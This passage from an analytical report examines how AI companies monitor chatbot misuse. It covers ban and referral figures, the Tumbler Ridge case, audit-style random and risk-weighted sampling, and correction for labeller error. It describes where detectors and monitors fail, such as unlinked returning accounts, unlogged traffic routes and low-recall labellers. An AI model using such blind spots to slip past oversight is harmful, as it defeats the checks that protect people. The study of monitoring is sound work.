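Bans rose nearly eightfold in six months, but harm may not have risen as much. The count includes breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on which countries may use Claude, so a ban for signing up from an unsupported country counts the same as a ban for writing ransomware. One operator can also account for thousands of bans, as with the pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's threat report. More users, more fake sign-ups or a stricter detector could each have produced the rise.

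We can't tell from the figures how many bans were correct either. Successful appeals amount to 0.4% of bans in the first half of 2026, but that would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. Many innocent people may have opened another account or gone to a competitor instead. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, and if users who did not appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate, 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true error rate could be almost anywhere between 0.4% and 10.6%, or outside that range if the appeal reviewers make mistakes. Experienced reviewers could settle the question by re-examining a few hundred randomly chosen bans without knowing the original verdicts.

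Reports to authorities have similar problems. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a figure of 126,597. OpenAI has explained that several reports can concern the same user or item, so the totals do not show how many people offended. They are also a poor guide to how reporting works for other harms, because about 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known illegal images, which requires very little judgement about a user's intent.

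Reports of planned violence depend almost entirely on that judgement, and they are much rarer. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has over a billion users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million people. It did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

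### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to The Canadian Press (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy. About a dozen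 employees debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard.

The detector worked and reviewers took the flag seriously, but the rule for what to do next failed. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, and a plan that far off could hardly have counted as imminent. OpenAI's descriptions of the rule differ on whether a plan had to be imminent. The Standard quotes a statement referring to a "credible or imminent" plan, which would cover a credible plan for a distant date, while O'Leary's "credible and imminent" would not.

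The ban may have made the attacker harder to follow. She used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users failed to link to her. OpenAI discovered the account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police. A ban stops the model from helping through one account, but it also warns the user and ends the company's ability to monitor them there. After banning someone who might be planning violence, a company should search for new accounts.

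O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria with help from experts on mental health, behaviour and policing, so a referral no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its detectors' thresholds. The policy it published in April still requires a risk to be imminent and credible, so referrals depend heavily on how reviewers interpret "imminent".

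Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable given the evidence the reviewers had. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about the attacker's use of its products, opened an investigation in June 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court. Several victims and their families are suing the company. The province has also sued it in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

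### When to tell the police

The case for a duty to warn is that the company may be the only one to know about a threat. The police can combine a tip with information the company lacks, such as whether the person owns a gun or has made threats before, before judging whether the person is dangerous. When the possible harm is a mass killing, even a small chance that a report prevents it can outweigh a good deal of trouble for people who turn out to be harmless.

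The large majority of people whose conversations are reviewed will turn out to be harmless, and review has real downsides for them. Even when the cascade works well, staff at the illustrative service read about 200 harmless private conversations a day, or 73,000 a year. People tell chatbots about their anger, their fantasies and the novels they are writing. If they expect strangers to read this and perhaps call the police, some who need help with violent thoughts will stop asking for it. Tumbler Ridge is also weak evidence about where to set the threshold, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned whose owners never hurt anyone.

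A case in Brazil supports both sides. For almost two months, a 36-year-old farmer sent ChatGPT messages that, according to the police, were about killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The police arrested him on June 19, 2026, believing that he planned to act by the next day. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) reports that the police found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, and that a police chief said the search had confirmed everything OpenAI reported. The man denies any intention to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody, and by late September prosecutors had not charged him.

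Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to a report of this case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. OpenAI may be right, and the referral may have saved a child's life. But the objects and messages that were found do not prove that the man would have acted, and after a successful intervention it is usually impossible to know. His lawyer also complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) said it was important to analyse the full context of such conversations. A message can look different if the model suggested the idea or the user was continuing a story, so a referral should include both sides of the conversation.

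The right threshold depends heavily on what the police do with a report. Suppose one in 200 people referred would otherwise attack someone. A year of referrals at OpenAI's recent rate would then include about four future attackers and 800 people who would not have attacked anyone. To stop the four, most people would probably accept a local officer visiting each of the 800, but far fewer would accept each of the 800 spending two months in jail. The company cannot control how the police respond, and the response varies between countries, so a single worldwide threshold is hard to defend.

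The one-in-200 figure is invented. To find the real one, companies would have to record what happened after each referral. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, and it has not said which figures the report will contain. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals where police found a weapon or a concrete plan, the number where they found nothing, and the number where OpenAI never learned the outcome.

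## What a random sample can rule out

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations learn nothing about the rest. The simplest way to check the rest is to read a random sample of conversations. On the illustrative service, this will almost never turn up a dangerous conversation, but a sample with none still puts an upper limit on how common they can be. Auditors have standard methods for calculating that limit.

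### How auditors use samples

Many audits once covered every transaction. Auditors turned to samples early in the twentieth century as companies grew, according to *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Current sampling rules include the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of an international standard, and the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which applies to American public companies.

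Auditors often use a sample to test a *control*, a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that a manager must sign every payment. The auditor first sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest share of unsigned payments at which the control would still be reliable enough. The *expected rate* is the auditor's guess at the real share, based on last year's audit or a small trial. The auditor also chooses a *confidence level*. At 95% confidence, a control that fails at the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

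In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable failure rate is 5%. The control passes if the auditor checks 60 items and finds no failures, but two or more failures may be too many. An auditor who expects some failures needs a larger sample, because an acceptable rate is harder to distinguish from an unacceptable one when the two are close. For the same tolerable rate and 95% confidence, the AICPA gives a sample size of 59 if the auditor expects no failures, 93 if the expected rate is 1%, and 361 if it is 3%.

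The total number of items hardly matters. AICPA's sample size is 93 whether the ledger has 5,000 items or 100,000. Likewise, a random sample of 3,000 conversations is about as informative when drawn from 100 million as from 1 million.

An auditor can tolerate missing signatures on 5% of payments because most unsigned payments are still genuine. But the PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could make the accounts seriously wrong by itself. By that standard, a company should scan all its traffic for help with weapons. An auditor can find the largest payments by looking at the amounts in the ledger, but conversations have no such label. The nearest substitute is a detector's score, which may be wrong.

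### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Suppose a share p of all conversations is dangerous. One randomly chosen conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independently chosen conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the sample to contain at least one dangerous conversation with probability C, the chance of a clean sample must be 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

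n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Auditors call this approach *discovery sampling*. With p at 5% and C at 95%, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to AICPA's 59.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, so n is about 3 / p. If n sampled items are all clean, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 / n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper.

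*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the earlier paper. A substance that radiologists give patients before a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. Doctors have given a new substance to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The upper limit on its risk is 3 / 167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. If the two were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients.

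The table applies the formula to the illustrative service, with its 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 daily reviews.

| Share of conversations that are dangerous | Dangerous conversations a day | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Reviews for a 99% chance | Time needed for the 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 million | 59 | 90 | under an hour and a half of a 24-hour day |
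| 1% | 1 million | 299 | 459 | under a day |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 100 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 8 years |

A clean sample of 3,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of conversations are dangerous. That still allows up to 100,000 dangerous conversations a day, a thousand times the number assumed in the example. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million clean reviews, or eight years of reading. The result would be an average over those years, during which the users and the model would have changed.

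If the sample contains a dangerous conversation, the upper limit on the rate of such conversations rises. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.75 if the sample contains one and 6.3 if it contains two, according to AICPA's factors. One dangerous conversation in a sample of 3,000 gives a best estimate of 1 in 3,000 and an upper limit of about 0.16%.

A language model could read 3 million conversations much faster than people can, and at the one cent per conversation assumed earlier, it would cost $30,000. But if the model found nothing, the company could conclude only that dangerous conversations the model can recognise are rare. The same problem affects human readers on a smaller scale. If they overlook 30% of the dangerous conversations they read, finding none in a sample of 3,000 gives an upper limit of 0.14% on the share of conversations that are dangerous, instead of 0.1%.

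### Upper limits and estimates

The clean sample of 3,000 doesn't rule out 100,000 dangerous conversations a day, but it is also compatible with none, so it doesn't show that the service probably has 100,000. A clean sample is 99.7% likely if there are 100 dangerous conversations a day and 74% likely if there are 10,000. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so anyone unsure which is true should be almost as unsure after three days of reading.

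Winkler and colleagues warn that an upper limit can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. About 1 baby in 250,000 had the disorder she tested positive for. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) calculated in *The First Positive* that her chance of having the disorder was 1.7% if the test's false-positive rate was at its upper limit of 3 in 13,000, and 100% if that rate was zero. Their preferred estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, drew on expert judgement as well as the test record and gave a chance of about 5%.

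Here, a high estimate of the false-positive rate made a serious illness look less likely, even though such an estimate seems cautious. A company can make the same mistake with a detector that raised no false alarms in testing. If the company uses the upper limit on the false-positive rate in Bayes' rule, it will underestimate how many flags are real and may dismiss some that deserve attention.

Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from an explicit judgement about which rates are plausible and updating it with the sample. This uses more of what the company knows, but the answer depends heavily on the starting judgement. For the 167 patients, several standard ways of expressing "no prior knowledge" give 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. A company that reports such an estimate should also publish its starting assumptions and the rule-of-three limit.

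### Many conversations from one account

The formulas assume that each item in the sample is drawn independently. AICPA gives the example of an auditor who checks every payment voucher from three days of the year. The auditor has sampled only three units out of about 250 working days, however many vouchers those days include, because vouchers from one day may share a clerk and the same mistakes.

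Conversations from the same account are alike. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, all of the attacker's conversations are dangerous, and every account is equally active. A reviewer who reads one conversation from each of 3,000 accounts has a 95% chance of finding an attacker. Reading 30 conversations from each of 100 accounts takes as much work, but the chance is only 9.5% because the reviewer has checked only 100 accounts.

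Survey statisticians use a rough formula for this loss. If a sample has n conversations, with m from each account, its effective size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how alike conversations from the same account are. At ρ = 0 they are no more alike than any others, and at ρ = 1 one conversation reveals everything about the rest. With 30 conversations from each of 100 accounts and ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 conversations are worth about 770 independent ones. A clean sample would then give an upper limit of about 0.4% instead of 0.1%. If ρ were 1, the limit would be 3%.

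Drawing conversations individually from all traffic mostly avoids this problem, because few of them will come from the same account. But a business customer whose software sends 10 million near-identical requests a day will still make up a tenth of the sample. If the company wants to know how many accounts are harmful, it should draw accounts at random instead. Reading several conversations from each account is then worthwhile, because one may not be enough to judge it.

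### The audit risk model

Auditors seldom rely on a sample alone. The *audit risk model* relates it to the other safeguards:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a serious error that everyone misses. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

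The PCAOB splits detection risk between tests on a sample and broader checks, such as comparing this year's totals with last year's. In one example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and assumes that a serious error is certain to arise. The controls would miss it 50% of the time, and the broader checks would miss it 30% of the time. The sample can then have a 33% chance of missing the error, because 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) is 0.33. Under the discovery-sampling formula, raising the accepted chance of a miss from 5% to 33% reduces the sample from 59 items to 22.

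For an AI company, inherent risk could be the chance that, within a year, someone asks a model for help with a serious attack and the model is able to provide it. Control risk is then the chance that refusals, blocks and identity checks all fail to prevent the help, and detection risk is the chance that the monitor does not find the case in time. If these were 50%, 10% and 20%, they would multiply to an overall risk of 1%.

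Reading conversations at random barely reduces detection risk. On the illustrative service, someone who has 50 dangerous conversations has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having at least one of them read, so nearly all of the reduction has to come from detectors that scan everything.

Critics of the audit risk model object that multiplying the factors suggests they are independent. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *Research Summary 1*, compare two firms that have identical controls, but one is inherently more prone to serious errors. The controls are more likely to let a serious error through at the riskier firm, so an auditor who looks only at the controls will underestimate that firm's control risk.

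Experienced auditors seem to know this. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases and found that their ratings of inherent risk and control risk rose and fell together. This is evidence that auditors adjust for the connection, but it doesn't show whether they adjust by the right amount.

The connection is probably stronger in AI monitoring, because attackers look for methods that defeat every safeguard. If the monitor misses 20% of all attempts but 80% of those that get past the refusals and blocks, the overall risk in the example is 4% instead of 1%. Multiplying the factors still gives the right answer if the company measures each one on the cases that got past the earlier safeguards, as with the stages of a cascade.

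The PCAOB's version of the model also assumes that auditors who examine a faulty item will almost always recognise the fault. That may be reasonable for invoices when auditors are well supervised, but it is a much less safe assumption for transcripts, because reviewers may read a dangerous request and believe the user's innocent explanation.

### What random samples are still good for

Small random samples work well for detecting failures that affect many conversations, such as a detector that has stopped running. A company could draw 300 conversations and check that the system logged each one and gave it a detector score. If all 300 pass, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

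The company must draw this sample from a complete list. The PCAOB notes that an auditor cannot find unrecorded purchases by sampling recorded ones, and has to start from something like later payments. Similarly, a sample from the monitor's own logs would have missed the contractor chats that Anthropic's system failed to record. Billing records or counts from the servers that run the model would be better starting points. If a sampled conversation has no log, the reviewer should count it as a failure, not replace it. The PCAOB and the FRC tell auditors to treat missing documents the same way when testing a control.

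A random sample of all traffic can miss a fault that affects only a small part of it. If the monitor does not check one route that carries 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of those conversations. Separate samples from staff, contractors and each type of customer would find the fault much sooner. With 59 conversations from each route, the company has a 95% chance of noticing a failure that affects 5% of that route's traffic.

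Auditors can test software with less work. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017), a chapter from a later edition of the AICPA's guide, explains that a program treats every transaction of the same kind alike until someone changes the program or its settings. One test of each kind may therefore be enough, provided the company controls who can make changes. Auditors can also feed the system a "test deck", a set of records with known properties. Similarly, an AI company could send known harmful requests through every route after each change and check that they reach the reviewers.

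Random samples also reveal common problems that nobody thought to look for. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any problem that affects 1% of conversations, such as a new kind of spam or a detector that wrongly blocks nursing students. The FRC suggests that auditors who notice a common feature among failures may check every item that shares it, and notes that such failures may be deliberate. Similarly, if a random sample turns up a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise, the company can search all its traffic for that disguise.

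Finally, random samples give an unbiased picture of ordinary use. Flagged conversations reflect what the detectors already look for, so they are a poor guide to how the mix of traffic is changing or how often the detectors flag harmless users. But the selection has to be properly random. AICPA describes a payroll that lists workers in teams of ten, each with one crew leader. An auditor who picks every tenth name will get either all the crew leaders or none. Similarly, a company that reads conversations from the first minute of every hour could get mostly automated jobs that customers scheduled to start on the hour.

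Choosing conversations with a random-number generator avoids this problem. The company can draw suspicious conversations more often and correct for this afterwards, as long as it knows each conversation's chance of selection.

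## Measuring how common harmful use is with risk-weighted samples

A sample that favours suspicious conversations can still give an unbiased estimate of the rate of harmful use if it is a *probability sample*, meaning that every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

### Two groups of conversations

The simplest version divides traffic into groups, called *strata*. Suppose a detector ranks the illustrative service's 100 million daily conversations by risk, and the riskiest 1% contains 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. About 1 in 11,000 conversations in this group is dangerous, so reviewers would find dangerous conversations there 90 times as often as in a random sample of all traffic. The other 99 million conversations contain ten dangerous ones, or about 1 in 10 million.

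Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations a day for 100 days, half from each group. They should find four or five dangerous conversations in the risky group and almost certainly none in the other. The company then estimates each group's rate separately and multiplies it by the group's size:

dangerous conversations a day = N₁ × (x₁ / n₁) + N₂ × (x₂ / n₂)

Here N is the number of conversations in a group each day, n is the number reviewed over the 100 days, and x is the number of those found to be dangerous. Each dangerous conversation found in the risky group adds 1,000,000 / 50,000 = 20 to the estimate, and each one found in the ordinary group adds 1,980. Finding five in the risky group and none in the ordinary group gives an estimate of 100 a day.

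This method gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far off. About 197 times out of 198, reviewers find nothing dangerous in the ordinary group, and the estimate leaves out its ten dangerous conversations. The other time, they find one, and the estimate rises by nearly 2,000. By the rule of three, finding nothing dangerous in 50,000 reviews of the ordinary group is compatible with up to almost 6,000 dangerous conversations a day there.

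Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the ordinary group, so concentrating reviews on the risky group increases the number of dangerous conversations found much more than it improves precision. The 100,000 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 460,000 random reviews would. The best split for precision puts only 23% of the reviews in the risky group. It matches the precision of about 600,000 random reviews but finds fewer than half as many dangerous conversations as the original split. A company should decide whether it wants to find dangerous conversations or estimate how common they are before it divides up its reviewers' time.

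### Selecting by value

Auditors often go further and give each item its own chance of selection. In *monetary-unit sampling*, every dollar in the ledger has the same chance, so a $50,000 invoice is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 one. To draw 100 items from a $10 million ledger, an auditor picks a random dollar from the first $100,000 and every 100,000th dollar after it, then checks the invoices containing those dollars. Invoices of $100,000 or more are always included. Each selected dollar represents $100,000 of the ledger. If an invoice recorded at $2,000 should have been $1,500, it is overstated by 25%, so the auditor projects an error of 25% of $100,000, or $25,000.

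The method is good at finding overstated invoices, because overstating an invoice makes it more likely to be selected. It is bad at finding understated ones and can never select an invoice recorded at $0. A detector's risk score can replace the dollar value, but then a dangerous conversation with a score of zero could never enter the sample.

### A weight for every item

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest that solves this problem. Each day it estimates what share of all views went to posts that broke a particular policy. Every post gets a weight:

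w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the post received that day, and s is its risk score from the site's detectors. The exponents ν (nu) and γ (gamma) control how strongly views and scores affect selection. ε (epsilon) is a small positive floor that keeps every viewed post selectable, even one with a score near zero. A post's chance of selection on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

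If both exponents are 0, every post has the same chance. Setting ν to 1 and γ to 0 gives the equivalent of monetary-unit sampling, with views in place of dollars. Pinterest sets both to 1, which weights each post by its views times its risk. Posts that have no score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new material is not left out. For an AI company that counts each conversation once, C is 1. To estimate the share of conversations that come from harmful accounts, the company can sample accounts and set C to the number of conversations each one had.

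The system can select the sample in one pass, without holding tens of millions of posts in memory. For each post, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U) / w, where w is the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest results, so posts with higher weights are more likely to be selected.

The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, which dates from 1943, then undoes the weighting by dividing each sampled item by its chance of selection. With Y equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise,

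estimated rate = sum of (C × Y / p) / sum of (C / p)

The risk score affects only which posts the system checks, so a worse detector makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 300,000 posts, of which about 0.5% were violations. When they made the risk scores much less informative, the 95% interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate.

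### An estimate by hand

This worked example uses a service with 10,000 conversations. The floor ε is 0.01, γ is 1, and each conversation counts once. The company makes 30 draws with replacement.

| Risk score | Conversations | Weight of each | Draws | Conversations each draw represents | Dangerous draws | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
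| 0.09 | 900 | 0.10 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.89 | 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 40 |

The weights in each row add up to 90, or 270 in all, so each row should supply about a third of the draws. A conversation with a score of 0 has a 0.01 / 270 chance of being selected on each draw, or 1 in 27,000. Over 30 draws, each selection from that row therefore represents 27,000 / 30 = 900 conversations. The estimate is 130 dangerous conversations out of 10,000, or 1.3%. Ignoring the weights in this estimate would give 5 out of 30, or 17%.

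Unequal weights have a cost, which the *effective sample size* measures. If a is the value of C / p for each draw, it equals

(sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The effective sample size here is about 12, so the 30 weighted draws measure something unrelated to risk, such as average conversation length, about as precisely as 12 random draws would.

The variance formula from Dobi and colleagues gives a 95% interval of 1.3% plus or minus 2 percentage points, or zero to 3.3%. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula relies on variation among the sampled items, and the ten sampled conversations with a score of 0 were all harmless. Ten harmless results are compatible with a dangerous-use rate as high as 26% in that row, which would mean more than 2,000 dangerous conversations. A company should therefore report a separate clean-sample limit for its low-score traffic alongside the weighted estimate.

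### Choosing the settings

Dobi and colleagues set up the sampling for each new policy in four steps:

1. Decide how small a change the estimate must be able to detect, guess the base rate from a pilot or a similar policy, and calculate the effective sample size this requires.
2. Start with ν at 1 and γ at either 0 or 1, and set the floor below the lowest score the detectors have produced.
3. Run both versions for a few days with the same number of labels, and record the effective sample size, the number of violations found and the width of the interval.
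4. Raise γ until the sample contains enough violations, but stop before the effective sample size falls below the requirement. If a few posts have enormous numbers of views, lower ν instead.

Their simulation shows why they recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. At γ = 2 the interval was about 15% narrower than at γ = 1, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of draws. At γ = 4 violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-score posts with very large correction factors dominated each estimate.

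Effective sample size can mislead on its own because it measures only how uneven the weights are, not the benefit of finding more violations. It fell from 100% of the draws at γ = 0 to 43% at γ = 1, even though the estimate was much more precise at γ = 1. When the detector got worse in the simulation, effective sample size hardly changed while precision fell, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations.

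### What the daily system achieved

Pinterest has run the system every day for more than a year. In three policy areas, weighting by risk made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as weighting by views alone did. A language model labels the sampled posts, following a policy description that specialists have reviewed. It processes over a million posts a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers did, and each label costs about 95% less. Results arrive within 24 hours instead of days or weeks, so Pinterest can measure daily what it used to measure monthly or quarterly.

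With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's usual rate. The same sample provides rates by country, part of the site and age of post, because Pinterest stores a breakdown of each sampled post's views.

Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, but the precision of its measurements implies that they are not extremely low. In the policy area with 100,000 daily labels, detecting a 6.5% change requires at least roughly 500 violations in each day's sample. Since weighting gives an elevenfold gain, violations there must make up at least about 1 in 2,000 views. That is hundreds of times more common than dangerous conversations on the illustrative service. With the same elevenfold gain, a sample of a million conversations from that service would contain about 11 dangerous ones. Even with perfect labels, an estimate based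 on 11 cases would have a 95% interval of at least plus or minus 60%.

### When the labels are wrong

Labels are never perfect, and for rare harms label error is a worse problem than sampling error. Let θ (theta) be the true rate, r the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate. The items a labeller marks, like those a detector flags, include both harmful and harmless ones, so

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

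Suppose a labeller checks all 100 million conversations on the illustrative service, catches every dangerous one and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. It will flag the 100 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. Recall has much less effect on this rate. If the labeller missed half the dangerous conversations, the total flagged would fall only from about 10,100 to about 10,050.

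Reviewers' mistakes distort a weighted estimate most when they occur in low-risk traffic. In the two-group example, each harmless conversation in the ordinary group that a reviewer marks as harmful adds 1,980 a day to the estimate. A reviewer who makes this mistake once in every 10,000 reviews would make it five times in 50,000, adding 9,900 to a true figure of 100.

Labelling errors can make the measured rate too high or too low, depending on how common the harm is. A labeller with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% overstates any rate below about 1% and understates any rate above it. Dobi and colleagues therefore write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. They also treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same posts and specialists have checked those that most influence the estimate.

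Changing the labelling model can also make harm appear to rise or fall. In one Pinterest policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points higher than that of a single trained reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. A majority vote of three models brought F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, to within 2 points of the single reviewer's. But a majority vote of three human reviewers scored about 3 points higher than the single reviewer, so one reviewer's labels are also an imperfect standard.

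### Correcting for a labeller's mistakes

If the labeller's error rates are known, solving the equation for θ gives the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for disease screening. It works well when f is small compared with the measured rate. For very rare harms, though, it subtracts f from a measured rate that is almost equal to f. In the next table, only the company's estimate of f varies. The true rate is 1 per million, recall is 90% and the real false-positive rate is 100 per million, so the measured rate is 100.9 per million.

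| Estimated false-positive rate, per million | Corrected rate, per million |
|---|---|
| 90 | 12.1 |
| 99 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 101 | −0.1 |
| 110 | −10.1 |

A 1% error in f is enough to double the answer or make it negative. To know f to within about 1%, the company would need to observe about 10,000 false positives, so people would have to verify about 100 million harmless conversations. At 1,000 reviews a day, that would take more than 270 years.

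Checkers also have to test the labeller on the kinds of items it will label. Dobi and colleagues draw their checking sample with the same weights as the main one, because a labeller may make more mistakes on high-risk or widely seen posts than on a convenient test set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing error rates across AI models requires assuming that the labeller makes the same mistakes on all of them. A company that measured its labeller's error rates on one model's conversations would need to measure them again after releasing a new model that writes differently.

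A labeller with low recall causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that looked for defects in the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. If such a labeller marks one item in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its exact error rates. The model studied marked nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover a rate from that. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a near-zero result is uninformative about the true rate. This is slightly too strong if recall is known to be 20% for the harm in question, because the result still gives an upper limit, five times higher than it would be with perfect recall. But a labeller that has never recognised a certain kind of attack may have no recall for it.

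### Newer methods for imperfect judges

Statisticians have recently returned to this problem because so many AI developers use one language model to grade another. Usually, the model alone labels a large set of items, and both the model and people label a small *calibration set*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both sets, whereas typical reports give only a single figure.

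*Prediction-powered inference* measures how much the model's rate differs from the human rate in the calibration set, and subtracts that difference from the model's rate in the large set. It doesn't require estimating r and f separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. A refined version also adjusts the weight given to the model's labels.

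These methods help little when the rate is one in a million. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, basic prediction-powered inference with the labeller in the table would need about 100 million human labels to get its standard error down to the size of the rate itself. The refined version would need fewer, about a million, because it gives the model's labels a weight of less than 1% and so relies almost entirely on the human labels.

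Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the labeller's error rates together, but allow only error rates that are plausible given the human labels. This introduces some bias but makes the estimates more stable when human labels are scarce. In their tests, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they grouped items by how confident the labeller was. A 30% reduction makes a typical error about 16% smaller, which is useful for ordinary evaluations but far too little to correct a hundredfold overstatement.

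For very rare harms, a more promising approach is to have people check everything the model marks as dangerous and count only the confirmed cases. The model's false positives then take up reviewers' time but do not enter the estimate. In the weighted sample of a million conversations with 11 dangerous ones, a model with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would mark about ten dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones. A risk-weighted sample contains more hard negatives than ordinary traffic, so the number of false positives might be several times higher, but reviewers with time for 1,000 conversations could still read everything marked. After a month they would have about 300 confirmed cases, enough for an interval of plus or minus 11% at best. At one cent each, the model's labels would cost $10,000 a day.

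The company would still have to divide the result by the labelling model's recall, which this procedure does not measure. Mistakes by the human reviewers would also still affect the result, and a single harmless conversation from low-risk traffic, wrongly confirmed as harmful, could outweigh many real cases.

Anthropic's search of its contractor chats shows how much human checking can change the result. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts, but only 62 remained after Anthropic set aside those from its own teams and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately test a model's safeguards. Staff read all 62 and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The search covered every chat from the affected period, so there was no sampling error, but it is uncertain how much Sonnet 5 missed.

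### Reading published rates

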